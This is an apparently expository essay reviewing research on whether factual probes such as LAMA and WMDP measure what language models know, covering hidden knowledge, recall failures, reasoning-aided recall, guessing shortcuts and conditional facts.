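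Adding qualifiers supplies the missing quantities and many of the missing conditions. Qualifiers work less well for exceptions, because an absent qualifier could mean that the condition makes no difference or that nobody recorded it. Somebody also has to decide in advance which qualifiers to allow. Safavi and Koutra make the same point about databases in general, noting that fixed schemes give consistent answers but limit what people can store and express, and are often highly incomplete.

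Triples with enough qualifiers could record the whole bread table, including the order of the rules. Plain triples could too, if each rule had a name: (rule 2, requires, foaming yeast), (rule 2, requires, overheated liquid), (rule 2, recommends, yeast from the same packet). Triples can therefore express a procedure, and any critic who says otherwise is wrong.

These triples are hard to test one at a time. "What does rule 2 recommend?" means nothing to a person who hasn't seen the list. To make the question fair, the tester has to describe the foam, the milk and the dough, which turns it into a small problem for the model to solve. Facts can still store this knowledge, as the reply argues, but probes can no longer test it with the isolated questions that made them easy to run and score.

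Ryle considered an early form of this reply, that knowing how consists of knowing truths of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such". He answered that someone could accept any number of these and still not know how to cook. That matters less if all we want from a model is advice. His stronger answer is that somebody had to draw those generalisations from experience, and doing that soundly is itself a skill. A list of conditional facts covers only the failures its writer had in mind, so when the dough fails for some other reason, the baker needs an adviser who can work out a new rule.

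### Know-how that nobody has written down

Some know-how may never have been written down. Ryle says that people who have mastered a method "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. Recipes tell bakers to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, but experienced bakers judge this by feel, so beginners still stop too early. Experts sometimes describe their own skill wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ball players, who believe they watch the ball all the way into their hands when their eyes actually jump ahead of it.

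If no text contains this tacit knowledge, a model trained only on text can't have read it. A fact probe can't test for it either, because the question-writer would have to write down the answer. Someone wrote down the answers to WMDP's troubleshooting questions, so any tacit knowledge in them is tacit only in the looser sense that it rarely appears in print.

The looser sense probably covers a lot of know-how, and it gives critics a weaker argument. People post questions about failed loaves, with photographs and long replies, and a model trained on thousands of these exchanges might combine them into advice that no single writer set down. For know-how that can't be put into words, the model may be irrelevant, because the user has to learn the skill physically. Unlike written questions, laboratory trials with novices can test whether they learn it.

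The case of HM, a patient who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery, suggests that many skills mix practiced ability with factual knowledge. Over ten trials, HM got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror. But he needed someone to tell him what the task was before each trial, so the skill depended partly on something that people could put into words. This counts against the long-held view among psychologists that his improvement proved skill and factual knowledge are separate.

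### Where the two sides disagree

How much we can learn about a particular model from a fact probe depends on five questions that experiments can address but the philosophical arguments don't settle.

1. Does a wrong answer show that the model lacks the fact? The lower-bound defence of LAMA and the argument from a low WMDP score pull in opposite directions here.
2. Does a right answer show that the model knows the fact? It does under LAMA's working definition. Fierro and colleagues would also want to see what else the model believes, and most of the people they surveyed would want to rule out luck.
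3. Do separate facts add up? Anderson's theory leaves room for a model that has all the facts and assembles them as needed, using general rules. Ryle's pupil has everything he needs in front of him and can't take the step.
4. Do fact scores predict skill? They might, even if Ryle is completely right about what skill is. People who can recite a lot of chess maxims are probably better players than people who can't, simply because both come from spending time on chess.
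5. Does erasing the facts erase the ability? That depends on which facts the ability uses. A baker who forgets that the gas in bread is carbon dioxide will fail the first question on the list and can still save the loaf.

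## Whether a wrong answer shows that the fact is missing

A language model asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club may wrongly name a band other than Oasis. A fact probe scores that answer zero whether training left no trace of the gig in the model's parameters or left one that the question failed to bring out.

Several research groups now argue that models often fail to produce facts they have learned. On their view, fact probes measure how easily a model can retrieve what it has learned rather than how much it has learned. Petroni and colleagues allowed for this when they called LAMA's score a lower bound, but the true figure could be slightly higher or much higher. The size of the gap matters most for a test like WMDP, where testers take a low score as a sign that dangerous knowledge is missing.

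### Answers ranked first but never given

One way to look for a stored fact is to ignore the answer the model happens to give and check how it rates all the candidates. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge this way. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers, score every answer using some signal from the model, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

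K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Suppose the question is where the Empire State Building is, and the candidates are two correct answers, "NYC" and "New York City", and three wrong ones, "Chicago", "Boston" and "Newark". There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. If the scores rank the candidates NYC, Chicago, New York City, Boston, Newark, then "NYC" ranks above all three wrong answers and "New York City" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or about 0.83. K reaches 1 only when every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

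The scores can come from the model's outputs or from inside the model. An output-based score can be the probability that the model would write a given answer, or the probability it gives to the word "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it is true. To get scores from inside the model, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it into a probability that the answer is correct. If K is clearly higher with the classifier than with any output-based score, the model has hidden knowledge.

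The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, each model gave its default answer and then 1,000 randomly sampled answers. A second language model graded all the answers, and the researchers added the right answer by hand if the model hadn't produced it.

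One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. There were two correct candidate answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking by output probability put the correct answer first in three pairs, asking Gemma "true or false" did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight. The answer it scored highest, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in any of Gemma's 1,000 samples.

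The classifier beat every output-based score for all three models and all four relations. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when the model also had to have given the right answer a probability below 1%.

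When the classifier picked the best of each model's own samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. But each question had only one wording, and the models answered without reasoning first, so an answer counted as "never produced" might have appeared under other conditions.

### What the classifier might be adding

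A trained classifier may contribute knowledge of its own. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on a separate set of questions, so it can't have memorised who makes the B58, but it could still have learned general patterns, such as which kinds of name tend to be right. Even if it hasn't, *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that such classifiers show only that information is available in a hidden state, not that the model uses it.

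*Revealing economic facts* (2025) partly addresses the worry that a probe learns facts from its labelled examples instead of reading them from the model. A linear formula fitted to hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the model's own written answers. So few examples leave little room for the formula to learn the facts from the labels. A version fitted without any labels for the statistic being estimated was also more accurate than the written answers. This is some evidence that the model stores facts it fails to state, but economic statistics tend to be correlated, so a formula learned on one may make good guesses about another that the model never stored.

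Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raise a different objection in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered yes every time, so it scored 50%. But a linear classifier could tell valid from invalid conclusions using the model's hidden states, with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gets 0.5.) The model therefore appears to have a great deal of knowledge that its answers don't show.

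They then compared the scores the model gave to "yes" and "no". "Yes" always scored higher, but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Ranking the conclusions by this margin alone gave an AUC of 0.89, so most of the supposedly hidden knowledge was already in the output scores, but the threshold for answering yes was badly placed. When the researchers required a larger margin to count an answer as yes, accuracy rose to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008.

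This is a serious problem for anyone who infers hidden knowledge from a poor yes-or-no score. It matters much less for the 40% gap, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold doesn't change. The *Inside-Out* study also included the probability of "True" among its output scores, which is close to the comparison recommended by Villuri and colleagues. Their task was checking logic, which may not behave like recalling facts.

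Another of their results is harder to dismiss. When models wrote out conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the answer, including length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the classifier. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the classifier. These models usually failed by writing fragments, so the failures could be spotted without examining the models' internals. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues, but its main comparison was with the model's own probabilities and didn't test for them.

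Other recent work finds a smaller benefit from using hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined them with information from the output to spot wrong multiple-choice answers, and the AUC rose by about 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of correctness by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise. The paper suggests this is because hidden states must reflect whether a model will decline a question or make something up, which depends on the model itself, but need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world.

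Both papers measure something slightly different from K, because they predict whether a given answer is wrong without ranking the alternatives. Still, together the results make 40% look more like a figure for three small models on four relations than a general estimate of hidden knowledge in language models.

### Encoded but not recalled

The other main line of evidence doesn't require a classifier or access to hidden states, so it can cover much stronger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding a fact from recalling it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it learned from. It can recall the fact if it can also answer questions about it in a new wording or direction.

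They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it continue. In a second task, they ended the same text with a question. A fact counted as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if the model was right more than half the time on each of four questions asked without the article. They ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected more than 4 million answers.

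The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% when they answered without thinking. So most of their mistakes were about facts they could reproduce when given the right passage.

The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts, although researchers had usually taken poor scores on them as a sign that models run out of room to store them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

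Small models do lack many facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%. As the Gemma 3 models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of their errors. A wrong answer from a small model is therefore much better evidence of a missing fact than one from a large model.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact but all four of four to know it. Calderon and colleagues reasonably argue that one successful reproduction is enough to show storage, while knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. Under a less strict rule that counts only the questions that ask for the fact in its original direction, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of what it had encoded, which still leaves a gap of about 17%.

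A hundred words of context might also help a model guess. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess and by turning thinking off in the encoding tests. The smallest Gemma did poorly, which suggests that the passages contain few clues, although a stronger model would presumably be better at using them. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, because developers are likely to include it in training. The 95 to 98% may not hold for facts that appear only in specialist papers or laboratory manuals.

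### Reversed questions and changed formats

Half of the questions in that study reversed the order in which the article mentioned two things. If the article mentions Oasis before the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis played its first gig, and the reverse question asks who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Models often answer the direct question correctly but fail the reverse one. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse" in 2024, after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer "What is B?"

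GPT-5, answering without thinking, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer. When they put the same questions in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. This is evidence against the usual explanation, which is that models learn the link in only one direction.

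The multiple-choice result doesn't quite prove that, because a model that has stored only the forward link could take each band on the list, recall where it first played, and choose the one that matches the Boardwalk. Without a list, it has no band to start from. The result does show that a wrong answer to a reverse question is poor evidence that the fact is missing. LAMA blanks out only the object, so it would mark a model with only the forward link correct on Oasis, while a test that asked for the band would mark it wrong.

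Changing the format can matter as much as changing the direction. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) used OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved throughout training. They followed 230 facts through six formats, such as filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging a statement true or false. If a model stored each fact in one place, a fact it could give in one format should also appear in another format once the model was competent at that format. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the fact had not appeared in the second format by the expected point. The figure for a larger OLMo model was similar, at 50.3%.

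The researchers also searched four other models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that a model needs to recall one fact in one format but not in others. In a typical result, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29 to 89%, but cut accuracy in the other formats by at most 8%. The search was designed to find sets with separate effects, so it shows that such sets exist but not how much of a model's storage is separate. The training histories are stronger evidence because there the researchers only observed when each fact appeared.

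This evidence slightly favors WMDP, since a model that picks from a list doesn't have to produce the answer unaided. But a model that could explain a fact in its own words might still pick the wrong option, since even facts that OLMo first got right in a free-response format often didn't carry over to the other formats on time.

### Recovery by thinking

Giving a model more time to think fixes some wrong answers, as we would expect if they often come from failed recall. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts that a model had not encoded. With thinking on, the strongest models failed to recall only 11 to 12% of all the facts.

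Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it cut the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a single fact, such as where Oasis first played, even though recall doesn't have steps that build on each other as arithmetic does. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They used SimpleQA Verified and another set of questions built from Wikidata triples, and measured the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for k up to 100. Thinking raised this chance throughout, and nearly doubled it in one case. The models could therefore give some right answers with thinking on that they failed to give in a hundred attempts with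 it off. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation, regardless of the content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. For example, without thinking, the model answered that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after either real thinking or filler. Adding more filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens, then began to reduce it.

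The rest comes from recalling related facts, which the paper calls factual priming. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, deleted any that gave the answer away, and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking turned off. It did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. In the paper's example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it had listed the first nine. That looks more like counting along a list than being reminded of the answer by related facts, but the average gain came from questions that mostly require a single step.

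Priming can also backfire, because the related facts come from the same unreliable memory. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would explain part of this difference. A smaller gap remained in comparisons between attempts at the same question.

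The format experiments suggest another mechanism. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parts of Gemma 2 9B used to recall a fact in one format, accuracy in that format fell by 20 to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it thought first. Switching off the parts used for a different format barely affected direct answers but lowered accuracy with thinking. A model that thinks about a multiple-choice question can apparently also draw on what it stored for open questions.

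Even with thinking on, a model's score may understate how many facts it has stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers can train them to recall more of what they have stored.

WMDP's original scoring method did not let the model think before answering. A tester who wants to infer missing knowledge from a low score can easily check this by rerunning the questions with thinking on. A score that stays near 25% would make the inference considerably stronger but not conclusive, because models failed to recall some encoded facts even with thinking on.

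### Asking for everything at once

Every test so far depends on someone choosing the questions, so it can't show whether the model knows about the Boardwalk club unless someone thinks to ask. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call this availability bias and try to avoid it with a benchmark called BeQu, which gives the model the name of a person, place or thing and tells it to list all the facts it knows as triples. A second model then compares the list with Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that those sources support. Recall is the share of about 110 reference facts per subject that the model's list covers.

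The models fell short mostly by leaving facts out. None of the 20 models tested covered more than 35% of the reference facts. Gemini 3 Flash covered the most, at 34.9%, and the sources supported 64% of what it wrote. GPT-5 Nano was right far more often, at 92.8%, but covered only 8.9% of the reference facts.

Unlike a fixed set of questions, open-ended prompts show which facts a model produces without being asked for them and what it outputs as true about subjects that no question writer would pick. They also show how often a model makes up facts. Given 100 names of things that don't exist, GPT-5.4 made up facts about 22 of them, and Llama 4 Scout did so for 91.

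These probes are much worse at showing that a fact is missing. The prompt gives the expected number of facts as 50 to 100 or more for a famous subject and perhaps only five or ten for an obscure one, so the model could easily stop before listing everything it can recall. It left out more facts when it was limited to a fixed list of relations. The judging is also rough, since the second model's recall decisions matched those of human markers in only 75% of the cases they checked.

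How much a model writes also depends on how readily it gives an answer. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects and covered 17.2% of the reference facts. At high effort, it returned nothing for only 15 and covered 30.6%. Results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed with effort, but GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, at least twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to list facts about people. If so, the empty lists are not evidence that it lacks those facts.

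## Whether a right answer shows that the fact is known

A model can answer correctly without knowing the fact, so its score on a fact probe may overstate how many facts it knows. This weakens the defence of LAMA scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge.

### How far common answers go

LAMA's baseline, a program that always names a relation's most frequent object, scores 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, against BERT-large's 32.3%. On one-to-one relations, where no answer is common, the program scores 1.8% and BERT-large 74.5%. On many-to-many relations their scores are nearly equal, at 22.0% and 24.3%. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT's good results might not be "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which words tend to appear together.

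It would be wrong to subtract 22 from 32 and call the rest knowledge, because BERT-large may know some of the facts that the program gets by luck. A rough correction is to suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)g, which gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With s = 0.323 and g = 0.220, k is about 0.13. This calculation assumes that BERT-large gives the most common object whenever it doesn't know the fact. That assumption is too simple, but the result shows how much guessing could matter. For a question about an exact date of birth, such as the one about Mohammed Racim in SimpleQA Verified, g is close to zero and the correction hardly changes the score.

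Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested directly for guessing by building a second set of Wikidata facts with the same 41 relations as LAMA, in which every answer to a relation appears equally often. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set, but its pattern of answers barely changed. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions on average, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. The researchers also hid the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT-large's predictions without the subject correlated at above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included.

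Cao and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are not reliable stores of facts. That seems fair, but BERT-large scored 16.5% on their balanced set, where always naming the same object would score only 1.7%, so it must have been using the subject. The balanced set probably also has more obscure answers, which would account for some of the drop.

A model can use the subject to answer correctly without knowing the fact, because a name can suggest the answer. For example, it can guess that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden from how her name sounds. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, report scores on a version of LAMA that leaves out the questions in which names help. BERT-base scores 31.1% on the full set but 21.8% on this version, slightly less than the 23.8% for always giving the most common answer.

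### Prompts that learn the answers

Many researchers tried to raise LAMA scores by automatically finding better prompt wordings. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6% this way and described the result as a "tighter lower bound" on what the models know.

Such a search needs training facts, so it tries candidate wordings on a separate batch of Wikidata triples and keeps the wordings that score best. The method looks safe because the batch contains none of the test facts, and learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone find out where John Donne was born.

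But one can still tell from the batch which answers are common. Cao and colleagues give an example from the relation for where a person worked. The hand-written template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y", found by a search, scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplace, but it scores higher because the places the model predicts from it happen to match the answer key better.

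Zhong and colleagues extended the search with OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the template with vectors that needn't match real words. It adjusts these vectors to make the model answer correctly as often as possible on 800 training facts per relation, while the model's parameters stay fixed. BERT-base's score rose to 48.6%, and the researchers then asked how much of this came from BERT and how much from the training facts.

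They first fitted two simple statistical models to the training facts alone. One learned only how common each object is for each relation, P(o | r), and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, a naive Bayes classifier, also used the words in the subject's name, P(o | r, w₁, …, wₙ), and scored 24.6%. It reached 62.0% on the relation "manufacturer", since a name like "Chevrolet Impala" contains the answer.

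Next, the researchers reset all of BERT's parameters to random values and ran the prompt search again. A reset model holds no facts, so any right answer must come from the training facts. OptiPrompt still found prompts that produced some right answers, mostly by making the model name the most common object. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches over real words, got no right answers from the fully reset model, but it got some when the researchers reset only the vectors that represent words. Fine-tuning a reset model on the training facts worked better still, reaching about 21% accuracy according to *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022).

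Finally, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the naive Bayes classifier or either of two fine-tuned reset models could predict it, and hard otherwise.

| Prompts for BERT-base | All facts (34,039) | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

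AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written templates on the easy facts, but only two on the hard ones. One of its prompts, a string of words including "explorers voting municipal", made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about what position somebody held. OptiPrompt gained nine points on the hard facts, so it may have brought out knowledge that the hand-written templates missed.

The split between easy and hard facts can't show whether BERT knows any particular fact. BERT may know an easy one, and a better statistical model might predict some of the hard ones. But the split does limit the argument that trying more wordings can only bring the score closer to the truth. That argument holds when a person chooses wordings because they express the relation, but not when a program chooses them because they score well.

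### Changing the sentence around the fact

Another way to check a right answer is to change the sentence and see whether the answer changes when it should. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On many-to-many relations, its top answer was the same with and without the "not" for 54% of the facts. The right answer about birds therefore shows that BERT associates them with flying, but not that it believes they fly.

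They also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answered "talk". When the misleading word was a wrong answer that BERT-large had already ranked highly, its accuracy on many-to-one relations fell from 100% to 40%. Random words cut it to 78%. These drops suggest that BERT's recall is easily disrupted, but they don't show that the original answers were guesses, because a misleading word can keep a model from producing a fact it has stored.

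Rewording the prompt is a less demanding check. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 templates for 38 relations, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Because models often fill such blanks with words that aren't possible answers, they let the models choose only among the objects that the data listed for each relation. This also makes the task easier. BERT-large was right 48.1% of the time with LAMA's original templates. It was right with at least one template for 65.7% of the facts, and with every template for 29.5%.

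A tester who accepts any one success would therefore credit BERT-large with more than twice as many facts as a tester who requires success every time. The lenient rule also gives a guesser almost nine chances on average, because each relation has that many templates. Guessing can pass the strict rule too, since a model that always names the most common object gives consistent answers and is right on 23.1% of the facts.

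### Sorting recall from guesswork

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these checks into a method called PRISM. It sorts a model's completions into four kinds: ordinary text that states no fact, random guesses, answers based on surface cues, and exact recall. A completion counts as a factual answer only if it is the right type of thing, such as a place for a birthplace. It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings, and as a random guess if it appears for only one.

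PRISM separates exact recall from surface cues by checking whether the model could have reached its answer without knowing the fact. It replaces the subject with "he" or "she" to see if the rest of the sentence suggests the answer. It asks the model in which country or city the person's name is common. It also looks for the answer inside the subject's name. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is correct, none of these checks explains it, and the subject's Wikipedia page is popular enough that the model probably memorised the fact.

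To get clear cases of answers based on cues, the researchers asked about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL said that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine under six different wordings. An answer that stays the same across wordings can therefore still be a guess.

The researchers then examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues had treated these facts as known in their work on where models store knowledge. For 510 of them, GPT-2 XL could have inferred the answer from the sentence or the name. About 365, including some of those 510, concerned subjects so obscure that GPT-2 XL probably hadn't memorised the facts. Only 478 looked like exact recall.

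Causal tracing results also depend on whether the model is recalling a fact or guessing. The peak in the middle layers that Meng and colleagues took as a sign of stored facts appeared clearly for exact recall but not for guesses or answers based on cues. When Saynova and colleagues mixed the three in equal parts, the average still showed the peak, even though two-thirds of the examples were guesses or answers based on cues. A small network trained on the tracing results classified the four kinds of completion with 72 to 78% accuracy, where chance is 25%, so a model's internal states may eventually help testers spot guesses.

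PRISM can't prove that a particular answer was a guess, because a model that can guess where Astrid Lindgren was born may also know it. Its filters miss some cues, too. For example, they didn't flag the answer "philosophy" for Nina Schopenhauer, an invented person who shares a surname with a famous philosopher. The study also used only three models, GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, which are now old.

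A newer approach makes guessing less useful by using more plausible wrong answers. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 facts, with five candidate answers for each. In the random version, the wrong candidates come from other facts with the same relation. In the hard version, they are close to the right answer. For a capital, they include the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours, and for an Iranian's birthplace, they include other big Iranian cities.

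One model trained on English and then Persian scored 67.4% in English with random candidates and 51.6% with hard ones. The researchers had removed every sentence about the test subjects from its Persian training text, and in Persian it scored 42.4% and 32.4%. Even a model with no Persian training scored 31.4% and 26.0% on the Persian questions, where chance is 20%, so some cues survive in the hard version. The models have 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the gap may be a different size in larger ones. Hard candidates also give less credit for partial knowledge, such as knowing the right country but not the right city.

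### Shortcuts in a hazard test

In multiple-choice tests, the wording of the options can point to the answer. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP's biology questions, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

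Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on these questions before unlearning. After correcting for guessing, we can estimate that it knew about 52% of the answers if its guesses succeeded 25% of the time, but only about 33% if they succeeded 46% of the time. For a model that scores 90%, the two estimates are 87% and 81%, so shortcuts can't explain the highest scores. Low scores are harder to interpret. A model with no relevant knowledge could score 46%, and a tester waiting for a score near 25% would wrongly conclude that some of the knowledge was still there.

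O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. Three models guessing at random would all be right on only about 20 of the original 1,273 questions, so the options in most of the 405 must contain clues to the answer. A model the team trained on unfiltered text scored 73.3% on the dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest.

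This version still has shortcuts, because a question stays in if even one of the three models missed it. Their scores imply that the three models would get between 27% and 34% of the remaining 868 right without seeing the questions. A model that relies on other cues might do better, since nobody screened the questions against it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice shortcuts still raised some of their results.

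The repair may also throw out good questions. One of the dropped questions asks what an influenza enzyme does, and only one of its options is true of the enzyme. The options-only test can't distinguish a model that chooses that option because it is the longest from one that knows some virology and recognises the true description.

The other version removes the options from view. The model sees only the question, and the tester works out how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Longer answers have more tokens and so tend to have lower total probability, which the tester corrects by averaging over the n tokens of answer a:

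score(a) = (1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues call this a cloze test, though, unlike in LAMA, the model doesn't have to produce the answer itself. They used another language model, OpenAI's o3, to find 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with the answer "Both A and C", and removed them, which left 1,076.

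Hiding the options stops the model from comparing them, so it can't look for the longest. But the tester still scores the same four answers, and one of them may sound more like a sentence from a biology paper than the others, regardless of the question. The 405 questions with known shortcuts also stay in, except any that are among the 197 dropped. Some of the dropped questions ask which of several options would have the worst effect, so the repaired test has fewer questions that require weighing one fact against another.

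The cloze version can also make a score too low. A model that knows the answer but would word it differently may assign the exact phrase in the answer key a lower probability than a wrong answer with more familiar wording, and so be marked wrong. A low score on this version is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it looks.

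## Whether separate facts add up to conditional and compositional knowledge

Even a perfect fact probe, where every right answer came from a known fact and every wrong answer from a missing one, would only count separate facts. People who use a model often need to know which fact applies to their case, or what follows from several facts together. A model that knows every fact in the probe could still be unable to answer either question.

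### Facts that hold only under a condition

The right answer to the cloze "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is ___" changes over time. It was Boris Johnson in April 2021 and Rishi Sunak in April 2023. Adding a date gives the cloze a permanent answer, which is how the FACTS Leaderboard handles such questions. But a right answer to one dated question doesn't show that the model used the date.

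Suppose a tester asks a model who was US president on 1 July of each year from 1993 to 2008. The answer is Bill Clinton for the first eight dates and George W. Bush for the last eight. A model that ignores the date and always answers "Bush" scores 50%, which looks like partial knowledge. The tester can catch this by pairing each Clinton date with a Bush date and giving a point only when both answers are right, in which case the same model scores zero.

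The same method works for any condition. A tester could ask for the boiling point of water at sea level and on a high mountain, and check that the second answer is lower. Kassner and Schütze's test with "not", which BERT-large often failed, was a crude version of this method.

Facts that change over time are hard to collect. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) compared copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Most of the differences came from volunteers reorganising the database, for instance by reclassifying the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". The researchers therefore selected six relations, such as head of government, where a difference probably reflected a real change in the world. A probe built from the raw differences would have marked models as out of date for giving the *Encyclopédie*'s earlier classification.

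*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) provides some newer evidence that models can use a stated year, although that was not its purpose. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the model has to name the 1937 winner rather than just any famous laureate. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, while always giving the most likely answer to each type of question would score under 5%. Some of the questions are about elements or US states and involve no year, but Gemini could hardly have reached 60% without often choosing the right fact for the year.

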